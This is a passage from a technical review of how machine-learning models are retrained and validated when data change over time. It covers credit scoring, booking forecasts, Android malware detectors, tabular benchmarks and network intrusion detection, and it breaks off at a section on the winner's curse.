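| No change | 0.608 | 0.0350 | 0.1468 | 0.0321 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.0259 | 0.1449 | 0.0422 |
| Rolling retraining | 0.661 | 0.0246 | 0.1400 | 0.0309 |
| Selective action | 0.641 | 0.0319 | 0.1429 | 0.0286 |

AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Calibration error is the average distance between forecast and observed default rates, and the Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities. The last column adds the average yearly movements in AUC and calibration error.

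Rolling retraining was best on all three averages, so regular cold refits were clearly worthwhile here. The loans issued before 2010 were a poor basis for ranking borrowers through 2018, and recalibration couldn't fix that because it barely alters the ranking. Recalibration improved the probabilities on average but made their quality vary more from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum think each new recalibration function partly fitted the noise in a single year's loans.

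Rahman and Tabassum favour selective action because it had the smallest year-to-year change and cost much less. The case for it is weaker than the table suggests. The measure of change counts improvements as well as declines, and when only declines are counted, rolling retraining did better than selective action (0.0138 against 0.0166). They also set the selective policy's thresholds using results from the same nine years on which they scored it. The policies' uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and the range for the unchanged model excludes its actual value, probably because resampling whole years placed non-consecutive years side by side.

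The costs don't quite add up either. The paper assigns 5 units to a retraining and 1 to a recalibration, which gives the selective policy a total of 7, but the reported total is 12. Counting the initial training would explain the difference, but the unchanged model has a cost of zero. Both totals are far below the 45 units for rolling retraining.

A real lender couldn't have followed these policies as described, because the study assumes that all of a year's defaults are known by the end of that year. The study shows that retraining helped on later loans, but it doesn't report how the new models scored on held-out data before they entered service, so we can't tell whether validation would have identified the years when retraining helped most.

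### Refitting on an unusual period

Rolling retraining used three years of data, and Dutta's refits used four weeks. A short window lets the model adapt quickly, but it also makes one passing episode more likely to fill both the training and validation data.

Suppose a hotel group normally gets 100 bookings a day, and a festival raises that to 130 for four weeks. A team refits its forecast on those 28 days, using the first 21 for training and the last seven for validation. The challenger forecasts 130 and is exactly right in the validation week, while the incumbent still forecasts 100 and is wrong by 30. When the festival ends, bookings return to 100 and the challenger becomes the one that is wrong by 30. If the festival had ended a week earlier, the validation week would have revealed this error. A model fitted to a full year including the festival would hardly have changed its forecast,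 because average bookings over that year are 102.3 a day.

The longer window can also mislead. If the extra bookings were permanent, the model fitted to the year would be wrong for months and the quick refit would be right. The booking data look the same in both cases on the last day of the festival, so an operator has to know about the festival or wait for later bookings to tell them apart.

Something like this happened at Airbnb, the home-rental company. Katz's *How we knew COVID was over* describes a market where a large event brought many bookings forward and pushed one quarter well above the forecast. The team refitted the model early instead of waiting for the scheduled date. The refitted model projected the unusually high level forward, so the next two forecasts were too high. Its forecasts recovered only when the event dropped out of the training window. Had the team waited, it would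 have fitted the spike together with later quarters, which would have weakened the spike's influence.

Katz gives no error figures for this case and doesn't say whether the refit passed a validation test, so the case illustrates the mechanism without measuring it. Katz's advice is still sensible, which is to leave the model alone until the next scheduled refit if the miss is within the model's normal range of error. Teams usually refit early because something surprised them, so the newest data in the window are the data they understand least.

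Sometimes no refit is enough, because even a cold refit keeps the model's design. Before the pandemic, for example, Airbnb's forecasts for markets with little data drew on markets that had behaved similarly. These markets then recovered from the pandemic at very different speeds. Refitting the same model left errors at about three times their earlier level, and the estimates swung from quarter to quarter. Changing which markets could share information cut the error by a little over half compared with refitting.

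### Reading the gaps across refits

A team can run several kinds of refit on the same dates and compare their validation-to-forward gaps. If only the warm refit has a large gap, the inherited weights may be the cause. If the warm and cold refits have large gaps but the head-only refit doesn't, the cause may be retraining the earlier layers on the recent window. A large gap in the head-only refit alone suggests that the fixed features lack information needed to predict the later data. If every refit has a large gap, the likely causes are things they share, such as the window, the type of network or the training settings. The incumbent's gap on the same dates shows how much of the refits' gaps comes from the later data being harder.

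*How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) makes a similar argument about networks that approximate solutions to physical equations. After a move to a different family of equations, retraining only the head and the layers that rescale features (0.05% of the weights) was no better than starting from scratch. Retraining 35% of the weights gave lower errors in all four settings. The paper concludes that correcting the scale of the outputs was not enough, and that the network needed different features or new ways of combining the old ones.

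Such patterns are useful clues, but they depend on which later data a team tests. For Kumar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy on images of similar objects from another source fell by 14.9 points after full training and by 6.7 after head-only training, which suggests damaged features. On a new test set that closely imitated the original, accuracy fell by 5.0 and 9.1 points respectively, which is evidence against such damage.

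A bad model can also have a small gap. For example, a forecaster that gives every outcome the same probability has no gap. Besides changing different layers, the refits usually differ in the number of trained weights, the starting loss and the best learning rate.

In Dutta's stress test, the maintained incumbent also updated only its head and kept working, so the head-only refits' large gaps don't show that updating the head was harmful in itself.

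## Industrial tables and Android malware: how the validation set is drawn

Dutta validated each refit on the most recent week of past data. Many developers instead hold out a random sample of all their data. When the data change over time, the two methods can give very different scores and favour different models. Researchers who study Android malware measured this difference early on.

### Detectors that trained on later apps

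Developers build a malware detector by training a classifier on apps that antivirus engines have already judged to be malware or harmless. If they split these apps at random into training and test sets, many of the training apps will be newer than the test apps. This is a form of leakage, because the model learns from information that nobody would have had on the date of the prediction.

Leakage matters here because malware comes in families of closely related variants. A random split will probably put at least one variant of each family in the training set, which makes the family's other variants easier to detect in the test set. In real use, attackers keep releasing new families that have no variants in the training set.

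In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They tested two published detectors. DREBIN uses yes-or-no features of an app's code, and MaMaDroid uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another. They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged apps that are malware with the share of malware that gets flagged.

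DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83 under cross-validation, which divides the apps at random into ten parts and tests on each part in turn. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because the detectors also had fewer training examples in the time-ordered test. That test used only apps from 2014 for training, while cross-validation used apps from all three years.

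Pendlebury and colleagues set out three constraints for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app, a rule that earlier researchers had proposed. Malware and harmless apps in a test period must come from the same dates, because otherwise a classifier can separate them by age, for example by whether an app uses a recently added Android function. The share of malware in the test set must match its share in the wild.

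A high share of malware in the data can hide the effect of time. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with cross-validation and 0.96 on apps from the following two years. But a detector that labelled every app malware would score 0.947 on that test set.

### Area under time

To summarize how a detector holds up, Pendlebury and colleagues score it separately in each period after training, usually each month, and compute the area under time:

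$$\text{area under time}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{N-1}+\tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the scores, such as F1, in the $N$ successive periods. The first and last scores have half the weight of the others. If a detector scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, its area under time is (0.45 + 0.7 + 0.25)/2 = 0.7. A detector that scores 0.7 every month has the same area under time.

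Over 24 months, the area under time was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. Cross-validation had rated the network and DREBIN about equal, so it missed the network's advantage over the full period, though DREBIN was better for the first few months. On these results, a team that replaces its detector every quarter should prefer DREBIN, and a team that keeps one for two years should prefer the network. The score is therefore most useful when it covers the period when the model will be in use. Frequent replacement doesn't remove the problem either. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

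### One time-ordered split can be lucky

A single split by date can still mislead. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained detectors on one year of apps, tested them on the next, and repeated this for four pairs of years. These are the areas under time on one of their two datasets for DREBIN and DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same features:

| Training year and test year | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
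|---|---|---|
| 2014, then 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 2015, then 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 2016, then 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2017, then 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Someone choosing between the two detectors would have picked DeepDrebin if they tested only on 2018, but DREBIN if they tested on any of the other years. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. The training year may be unusually informative, or the data may change very little in the following year. A third detector, MalScan, scored between 0.42 and 0.53 in the first three tests and then 0.83 in 2018, the best result of the five detectors they compared.

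Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation across splits, and adding the yearly results when detectors are close. On that basis they rate DREBIN slightly better and more stable than DeepDrebin. The evidence for this is weak, because almost all of DREBIN's lead comes from 2017, and without that year both detectors average 0.75. On the second dataset, DeepDrebin had the higher average, 0.90 to 0.88.

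Much of the spread behind the standard deviations is also shared, since both detectors had their worst year in 2017 and their best in 2018. DREBIN's yearly leads of 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 and −0.02 are the useful numbers for choosing between them.

Splitting by date also requires dates that developers can trust. An Android app can carry the date its code was last built, but attackers can easily change this, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware also comes back into circulation. Chow and colleagues sampled apps with build dates in the same years from two versions of a large archive, one from 2019 and one from 2025, and got different mixes of malware families. They recommend using the date an app appeared in its market, which is closer to when a detector would have encountered it.

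Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Call Graphs* that Android datasets often contain the same app repackaged under several names, which can inflate a classifier's score. A random split will often put one copy in training and another in testing. Splitting by date only partly solves this, because copies can appear months apart.

### TabReD: rankings on random and later test sets

Much industrial data comes in tables, with a row for each case and a column for each measurement. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 tabular datasets that researchers had used to compare models. Eleven had leaks. Another 53 had no such faults but could have changed over time, and only 15 of those included the dates needed to check. Researchers had been choosing among tabular models largely on random splits, often without the dates needed to split by time instead.

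Rubachev and colleagues therefore assembled eight industrial datasets with dates. The tasks include predicting house prices, loan defaults, delivery times and temperature. For one experiment, they took three stretches of time from each dataset and split each stretch into training, validation and test sets twice, once by date and once at random, keeping the set sizes the same. They compared XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with two simple neural networks and with TabR, a network that looks up similar training rows before predicting.

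XGBoost's lead over the simple networks was larger on random test sets than on later ones in six of the eight datasets. TabR also looked better on random test sets, where it beat the simplest network at predicting restaurant cooking times and insurance sales, and beat XGBoost at predicting the weather. Scores generally varied more from run to run on later test sets.

TabR's weakness may come from its reliance on similar cases, which help only if they are still a good guide. *TabDivER* (2026) describes how similar rows from different dates can have different outcomes once the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and proposes retrieving a more varied set of rows. On the TabReD datasets, this helped TabPFN-v2, which can take in only a limited number of rows for each prediction. It worsened the results of TabICL, which can take in many more rows and already drew them at random.

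For XGBoost, Rubachev and colleagues suggest that decision trees may cope less well with change, or may be better at exploiting leakage in random splits. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the random split changed the training, validation and test rows at once.

### The same test set with different validation sets

Cai and Ye removed that difficulty. They kept each TabReD test set fixed, always later than the rest of the data, and changed only how they divided the earlier rows between training and validation. On a simplified timeline, let blocks 1 to 5 be the data from before release, oldest first, and block 6 the test data. Cai and Ye's four experimental splits were then as follows, with gains averaged over three kinds of neural network:

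| Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | train | train | validate | unused | test | reference |
| train | train | train | unused | validate | test | 0.59% |
| unused | train | train | train | validate | test | 2.21% |
| validate | train | train | train | unused | test | 1.30% |

A gain is a percentage rise in AUC or a percentage fall in prediction error, depending on the dataset.

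Moving validation from block 4 to block 5 improved performance by 0.59% with the same training data. When the validation rows come straight after the training rows, early stopping favours a model that predicts well a short way ahead, but in use the model will have to predict further ahead. Cai and Ye call this mismatch validation bias.

Moving the training data one block later, while keeping the same validation set, improved results by a further 1.62%. Cai and Ye call the delay between training and test data the training lag. ModernNCA, which also looks up similar rows, improved the most when this lag was shortened (2.19%), as one would expect if old rows are poor predictors of new ones.

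Nearly all of that 1.62% came from two of the eight datasets. Errors on house prices fell by 5% to 14%, depending on the network, and AUC for predicting which shoppers would redeem an offer rose by about 3%. Over the other six datasets the average gain was about 0.03%, and weather predictions got worse with all three networks. Cai and Ye note that the housing and shopping datasets are also the most unevenly sampled over time. They kept the number of rows in each set equal, so one block could cover a much longer period in some datasets than in others. Fresher training data clearly helped on those two datasets, but the average is a poor guide to what another team should expect.

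### Validating on the oldest data

TabReD's usual split trains on blocks 1 to 4 and validates on block 5, so training leaves out the newest data, which are probably the most like future data. Cai and Ye tried validating on block 1, the oldest, instead. With training on blocks 2 to 4, this did 0.91% worse than validating on block 5, but it leaves block 5 free for training.

Their recommended split uses block 1 for validation and blocks 2 to 5 for training, so the validation rows lie about as far before the training rows as the test rows lie after them. The method assumes that data change by about the same amount over equal stretches of time, in either direction. That assumption holds less well where rows are spread unevenly over time, as in the housing and shopping data.

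Cai and Ye compared this split and a random split of blocks 1 to 5 with TabReD's usual one, using eleven kinds of model:

| Split of the earlier data | Average gain on later data | Average change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.17% | +154% |
| Oldest block for validation | 2.18% | +17% |

So a random split, which ignores time, produced better models for later data than the time-ordered split meant to imitate deployment, probably because it lets the model train on rows right up to release. But on loan defaults, the random split lowered XGBoost's AUC to 0.845, from 0.863 with the usual split. Cai and Ye's split gave 0.864.

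The 154% average needs care because Cai and Ye measured the two spreads differently. They pooled 45 runs for each random result, from three random splits with 15 seeds each, while the time-ordered results came from a single split, so their spread reflects only the seeds. Including the uncertainty from the choice of split is fair, because a team that makes one random split does face it. The average is also dominated by models that had hardly varied under the usual split. The spread rose by 616% for LightGBM and 456% for XGBoost, both tree models with tiny standard deviations under that split, and by less than 2% for three of the neural networks. The median rise was 75%.

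The results also depend on the test set, which for each dataset comes from a single later period. Chow and colleagues' malware results show how much a change of year can matter, so another test period might favour a different split.

### The split can change which model wins

In December 2025, Cai and Ye noted in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* that the field still had no standard way to train models on tabular data that change over time. They therefore repeated their comparison with TabReD's usual split, random splits and their own split, using the same test data each time.

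Which of two strong models, CatBoost or TabM, ranked higher depended on the split. CatBoost is another tree model, and TabM averages the predictions of several neural networks. TabM had the better average rank with the usual split (4.6 against 7.0, where lower is better) and with random splits (4.0 against 5.4). With Cai and Ye's split, CatBoost had the better rank, 4.4 against 7.3. The rankings included 17 methods for two kinds of split and 20 for the third, so ranks are comparable only within one kind of split.

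The follow-up mainly presents a method that adjusts each input according to the date. A salary that was high ten years ago may be ordinary now, for example, so the method learns to shift, stretch and reshape the input over time. Cai and Ye argue that the benefit of such adaptation is "largely orthogonal" to the choice of split. The results for their best model support this, since TabM with the adjustment ranked first with all three splits. The results for MLP-PLR, a smaller network, do not, because the adjustment improved its average rank with their own split, made almost no difference with random splits, and worsened it with TabReD's usual split.

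### Selecting a model and estimating its future loss

Pendlebury and colleagues warn against random splits, while Cai and Ye found that they help. The findings are compatible because a validation set has two uses. One is selection, which includes deciding when to stop training and which settings or model to keep. The other is estimation, or predicting how well the chosen model will do on forward data.

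If validation overstates every candidate's performance by the same amount, selection is unaffected, but the performance estimate is too high. Cai and Ye judged each split by how the resulting model did on later data, so their results are about training and selection. They don't show that a model's score on random validation rows predicts its later score. Pendlebury and colleagues' malware results show how badly such a prediction can fail.

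*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) measured both effects by testing three click-prediction models on random held-out rows and on the nearest later day. Log losses were 0.393 to 0.399 on the random rows and 0.414 to 0.419 on the later day. AUC was higher on the random rows by 0.0135, 0.0139 and 0.0141 for the three models. The random scores were clearly too optimistic, but almost equally so for each model. Using random rows would have changed the models' order by AUC only if two of them had been within 0.0006 of each other.

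Developers probably can't measure this optimism once and subtract it from later scores, because in the study it varied with the start date. At a second start date, AUC on random and later rows differed by less than 0.001 for all three models, and two of them scored higher on the later rows. The effect on calibration error also became less uniform across the models. At the first date, the error on random rows was 55% of the later day's error for two models and 74% for the third. At the second date, it was 52%, 96% and 117%. A team that selects for well-calibrated probabilities therefore has less reason to trust random rows than one that selects by AUC.

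Random rows are unsuitable for either job in some tasks. *Beyond IID* (2026) distinguishes predicting *in* the future from predicting *for* the future. A lender that scores an application next month, using facts known on that day, is predicting in the future, so training on later applications and validating on earlier ones can be reasonable. A shop that forecasts next month's sales from its sales so far is predicting for the future, and later training data may contain the sales that the model has to forecast. Dutta's market data have the same problem in an extreme form. Consecutive inputs overlap almost completely, so a random split would fill the training set with near-copies of the validation inputs.

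### Comparing a challenger with the incumbent

A random validation set can favour the challenger over the incumbent because the two models trained at different times. Suppose the incumbent's training data end in June. In October a team collects the rows from July to September, holds out a random tenth for validation and trains a challenger on the rest. The challenger has trained on other rows from the same days as the validation rows, while the incumbent has trained on nothing from those months. From October onwards, both models predict beyond the period of their training data, so the challenger loses part of its advantage. Its validation-to-forward gap will therefore tend to be larger than the incumbent's.

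Cai and Ye's split can have the opposite bias and make the incumbent look better than it is, because it validates on the oldest rows, which the incumbent may well have trained on. The split is useful for training a challenger but unsuitable for deciding whether to install it.

A fairer comparison uses recent data that neither model trained on, such as the last two weeks of September. But then the challenger can't learn from those two weeks, which brings back the training lag. If the challenger wins, the team could refit it on all the data. That would remove the lag, but the team would be installing a model it had never compared with the incumbent.

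## Network intrusion detection: when old and new models are compared on unequal terms

A comparison can be unequal even on recent data that neither model trained on. The challenger may have learned from far fewer examples than the incumbent, or received inputs on a scale chosen for the incumbent. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested both handicaps in systems that monitor network traffic for attacks. Whether installing every retrained model improved or worsened detection depended on how they had built the challengers.

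### Why an alarm is not enough

Network intrusion detection systems classify flows, which are summary records of network connections, as harmless or part of an attack. A drift monitor raises a confirmed alarm when recent traffic keeps differing from an older reference batch by more than a set threshold. The team then trains a new model, the challenger, on the recent traffic. The standard procedure is to install the challenger after every confirmed alarm without checking it first. The team can instead check it on some labelled flows before deciding whether to replace the current model, though only later traffic shows whether the decision was right.

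An alarm goes off before the challenger exists, so it can't show that the challenger is better. The monitor's score also doesn't measure the incumbent's errors. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues examined 250 occasions when alarms had led to retraining and measured the challenger's lead over the incumbent on the next five batches of traffic. Within each of their three datasets, that lead had almost no correlation with the monitor's score (−0.01 to 0.05). It correlated much more strongly with the incumbent's recent accuracy (−0.67 to −0.70), so replacement helped most where the incumbent had been doing badly. This is partly because a model with 60% accuracy is easier to beat than one with 95%.

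Alarms are a poor guide in other fields too. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an input monitor flagged 43% of batches in one harmless setting, but only 13% in another where the model's errors had risen severely. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) retrained models after alarms on simulated data. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. When the rule linking inputs to outcomes had changed, it raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862 on one stream of data.

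Acting on every alarm can also make a model worse. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, reset a continually learning model whenever a detector raised an alarm. In 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, more false alarms were associated with higher error. On the data with the mildest change, even runs with a correct alarm had higher error than runs with no resets, mainly because those runs also had false alarms.

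### Three datasets and a constructed change

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues used three public datasets, CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. Their main tests used one kind of attack from each, all of which involve probing a network for weaknesses. Campos (2026) reports in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that the first two datasets contain about 2.8 and 2.5 million flows. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that ToN-IoT combines network records with data from connected devices and computer logs, which are hard to align in time.

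All such datasets need some caution. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven highly cited datasets by hand and found design flaws. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists wrong labels, inconsistent timestamps and duplicated packets among the errors users have reported in CICIDS2017 and a related dataset.

The researchers simulated the change over time in streams of 100 batches, each containing 128 flows, half of them attacks. The first batches came from an older pool of traffic. The share from a newer pool then rose steadily until batch 80, after which all the traffic came from the newer pool. Two features of this design favour updating. Challengers trained on flows drawn from exactly the current mixture, which a real team couldn't arrange. The change also went in only one direction, so a challenger's training data were usually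 closer to future traffic than the incumbent's were.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless flows let through. Guessing scores 50%. They compared never updating the model, always deploying the challenger, and deploying it only if it passed a check on 32 labelled flows, 16 of each class. The lenient version of the check required the challenger's balanced accuracy on those flows to be at least as high as the incumbent's, and the strict version required it to be higher.

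The researchers repeated each test with 30 random seeds. Each seed produced one stream, and every policy ran on it, so an unusually difficult stream affected all of them. The researchers then averaged the differences between policies. Thirty seeds give a good estimate of the random variation within one dataset, but not of the variation between networks.

### Preprocessing chosen for the incumbent

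In the original set-up, the researchers put the inputs on a common scale and compressed them to eight numbers, using settings computed from the incumbent's training data. Every later challenger used the same settings and trained on 512 flows per class, compared with 2,000 for the incumbent. Always deploying the challengers lowered balanced accuracy on ToN-IoT by 1.64 points relative to never updating.

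In a separate replication, each challenger computed its own scaling and compression from its own training data, and always deploying the challenger raised balanced accuracy on ToN-IoT by 1.03 points. On the same streams, always deploying challengers that used the incumbent's preprocessing lowered it by 4.95 points, a paired difference of 5.98 points. The difference between the replication and the earlier result is 2.67 points, but those two results come from different sets of streams, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preprocessing.

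The classifier was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which judges a flow by its similarity to some of the training flows. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, defines the similarity of two flows $x$ and $x'$ as

$$\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$$

Inputs with a large numerical range contribute most to the distance and can outweigh the others. With the setting used in this study, scikit-learn calculates $\gamma$ as 1 divided by the product of the number of inputs and the variance of all the input values. This adjusts for the overall scale of the data, but not for differences in range between inputs.

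Suppose a model has two inputs, both with a spread of 1 on the old scale. In new traffic, the first input's spread rises to 10 and the second's stays at 1. If the challenger has to use the old scale, $\gamma$ is about 0.0099. Two flows that differ by two spreads in the second input then have a similarity of 0.96, so the classifier treats them as almost identical, while a difference of two spreads in the first input gives a similarity of 0.02. If the challenger computes its own scale, both similarities are 0.14, and it can use both inputs.

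The example leaves out the compression step, but scaling seems to have been the main cause. In a further experiment, the two models shared only the incumbent's scaling step, and this reproduced almost all of the advantage the incumbent had when they shared all of its preprocessing. The harm under changing traffic was also specific to this classifier. Random forests, logistic regression and a small neural network did not lose on average, even in the original set-up.

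A challenger with its own scaling isn't necessarily safe, since Dutta's crypto refits computed new scales and still failed. A team may have good reasons to keep the same preprocessing in production. If it does, a poor result is evidence about challengers that use the incumbent's preprocessing, and retraining in general may do better.

### Too few training examples

Even when the traffic did not change, challengers with their own preprocessing reduced performance if they were trained on only 512 flows per class. In the replication, always deploying them lowered performance by 1.74 points on CICIDS2017, 0.65 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.38 on ToN-IoT. These tests had no alarms to prompt a replacement, so the researchers proposed one at random in about one batch in 20.

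Because nothing had changed, a new model was estimating the same boundary between attacks and harmless traffic as the old one, but from about a quarter as many examples, and its estimate was usually worse. The researchers then gave challengers 2,000 flows per class by adding 1,488 to the original 512, and the average loss disappeared. The table shows the effect of always deploying, in points of balanced accuracy compared with never updating. The first two rows share one set of streams, and the last two share another.

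| Traffic and challengers | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing, incumbent's preprocessing, 512 per class | +6.31 | +1.39 | −4.95 |
| Changing, own preprocessing, 512 per class | +7.21 | +2.55 | +1.03 |
| Unchanged, own preprocessing, 512 per class | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| Unchanged, own preprocessing, 2,000 per class | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The last row is unsurprising because a challenger trained on 2,000 flows from the same traffic is practically a copy of the incumbent. Training sets of equal size can still contain different amounts of information. For example, a recent week might contain 2,000 attacks of one type, while the incumbent's 2,000 came from many types over several months.

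More examples also helped when the traffic changed. Using 2,000 flows per class instead of 512 initially gave gains of 0.82, 1.66 and 1.00 points. The researchers then found that many flows were exact copies of others, including 36% of the rows in the UNSW-NB15 test, and that copies could appear in both training and evaluation. When they kept all copies of a flow together, the gains were 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points, mainly from fewer false alarms. On UNSW-NB15, the share of harmless flows wrongly flagged fell from 31.2% to 27.5%, which is still far too high for real use, and the detector caught slightly fewer attacks.

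Keeping exact copies together doesn't remove all the overlap. Campos points out that one attack campaign can produce many slightly different flows, much like the variants in a malware family, and recommends holding out whole campaigns.

### How much the losses vary

The size of the harm is much less certain than its direction. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues ran the original set-up on ToN-IoT with three different blocks of 30 seeds, using the same data and settings each time. The average loss from always deploying was 1.64, 1.97 and 4.95 points in the three blocks.

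A few very bad replacements explain much of this variation. In the third block, the median stream lost 2.4 points, but seven of the 30 lost more than ten, and those seven account for at least 2.3 points of the average loss. A block that happens to include fewer such streams will look much safer. Comparisons between policies on the same streams are therefore more reliable than any single figure for the harm.

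### What the 32-label check can catch

When challengers had to use the incumbent's preprocessing, the lenient check turned the 1.64-point loss on ToN-IoT into a 0.79-point gain. It also helped challengers that had their own preprocessing but too few examples. When the traffic did not change, it improved on always deploying by 0.75, 0.19 and 0.11 points in the three datasets, and the strict check improved on it by 1.68, 0.51 and 0.34 points.

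The strict check did well here mostly because it usually kept the old model. In a repeat of the CICIDS2017 test, always deploying the new model led to an average of 3.70 replacements per stream, compared with 0.23 under the strict check. Never updating was the best policy with these new models, so rejecting all of them would have done at least as well as the strict check.

When challengers had 2,000 examples per class, neither version of the check gave a clear average benefit, with or without a change in the traffic. The strict check lowered performance by 0.34 points in one test with changing traffic. Rules that estimated accuracy without labels also lost most of their apparent value when the challengers had enough data. A study that tests only challengers with too little data can therefore make almost any cautious replacement rule look useful.

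The check is also coarse. With 16 flows in each class, one more correct flow changes balanced accuracy by 3.1 points, which is more than most of the average differences in the study. If the challenger alone is right on 4% of flows and the incumbent alone is right on 6%, the challenger is 2 points worse, but it would still pass the lenient check about 47% of the time and the strict one about 26%.

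In the original set-up, 23% of the promotions allowed by the lenient check had negative value on later traffic. This is the study's closest match to validation favouring an unsafe replacement. Some of those challengers may have been better when checked and worse later, but others were probably worse from the start and scored better by chance on 32 flows. The paper doesn't separate the two causes. The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the losses, and replacing a model with an equally good one would produce a negative value about half the time.

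The check needs far fewer labels than the larger training set, which takes 2,976 more per challenger. But finding 16 attacks to label can take a lot of work. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, an analyst picking flows at random would have to inspect about 1,600. In a test that drew the 32 flows at random from such traffic, about two-thirds of the samples contained no attack, and the check no longer prevented the harm.

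### A guarantee about the checked traffic

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also tested stricter rules with a statistical guarantee. These score each labelled flow +1 if only the challenger is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the challenger will have the better score. If the challenger is no better, the gambler can't expect to make money and has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. The challenger is promoted only if the gambler reaches $10, so the chance of wrongly promoting it stays at or below 10% even if the results are checked as labels arrive.

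That 10% limit applies to traffic like the sample. Suppose 80% of today's attacks are type A and 20% are type B. The challenger catches 95% of type A and 50% of type B, while the incumbent catches 85% and 80%. The challenger therefore catches 2 percentage points more of today's attacks, but it will catch 10 points fewer if next month's attacks are split evenly between the two types. Even a check with unlimited labels from today's traffic would have favoured the challenger. In the gap identity, the guarantee concerns the challenger's validation lead and does not limit the difference between the two models' gaps.

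The guarantee also assumes that an inferior challenger has no expected advantage on the next flow, whatever the results on earlier flows. The researchers did not prove this for samples with a fixed number of attacks, and the error rate exceeded its limit when consecutive flows were strongly related. In the original set-up, none of the 506 promotions they could evaluate under these rules did harm, compared with 39% when the challenger was always deployed. Many of the 506 came from the same streams, so they don't support a precise estimate of the risk.

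### Thirteen replays in time order

The harm from always deploying appeared only in constructed streams. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, always deploying never did worse than never updating. The table shows the seven replays in the main paper. Its last three columns give the change in balanced accuracy compared with never updating. The last policy is the most demanding of the rules with a guarantee.

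| Training data and later traffic | Accuracy without updates | Always deploy | Strict check | Strictest guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Tuesday, then Wednesday to Friday | 59.0% | +14.78 | +11.50 | +0.16 |
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday, then Friday | 51.8% | +35.29 | +28.81 | +0.91 |
| CICIDS2017, Thursday, then Friday | 49.0% | +36.07 | +26.51 | +1.56 |
| CICIDS2017, within Wednesday | 84.7% | +6.47 | +5.77 | +0.56 |
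| CICIDS2017, within Thursday | 48.3% | +0.88 | +0.42 | 0.00 |
| UNSW-NB15, first 20%, then the rest | 82.9% | +8.35 | +11.13 | +10.76 |
| UNSW-NB15, first 40%, then the rest | 84.2% | +7.64 | +8.98 | +6.92 |

This is strong evidence against assuming that frequent replacement usually does harm. Updating helped even though the replays seem to have used the original set-up, with small challengers and the incumbent's preprocessing. When a new type of attack had left the incumbent performing no better than chance, caution meant losing substantial gains. The strict check lost 6 to 10 points in the two replays with the largest gains, and the strictest guarantee lost nearly all of the improvement.

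But four of the seven incumbents had a balanced accuracy below 60%, and a model that is close to guessing is hard to make worse. Harm would have been easiest to see in the three replays where the incumbent stayed above 80%. None of the 13 used ToN-IoT, the dataset with the largest losses under constructed change. The paper says ToN-IoT has no timestamps, but it also lists timestamps among the columns removed from that dataset.

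Thirteen replays are also too few to show that harm is rare. Even if all 13 were independent, finding no harm would be consistent with a harm rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. They are not independent, because five of the seven in the table come from the same few days of traffic and the other two share a single timeline.

Beating a never-updated model is also a low standard, because the incumbent may itself be a recent replacement. On the two UNSW-NB15 timelines, always deploying replaced the model 13.0 and 17.3 times per stream. The strict check replaced it 2.5 and 3.6 times and scored 2.78 and 1.34 points higher than always deploying. This suggests some automatic replacements were unsafe, even though updating helped overall.

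## The best of many candidates: back-tested trading algorithms and medical software updates

In the intrusion-detection tests, a worse model could pass a small check by luck. Luck matters more when a team scores many models on the same validation set and keeps the best, because the winner's score is often too high by chance. The winner then tends to perform worse on new data than it did in validation, even if the data never change over time. This effect is called the winner's curse.

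### Why the winner looks too good

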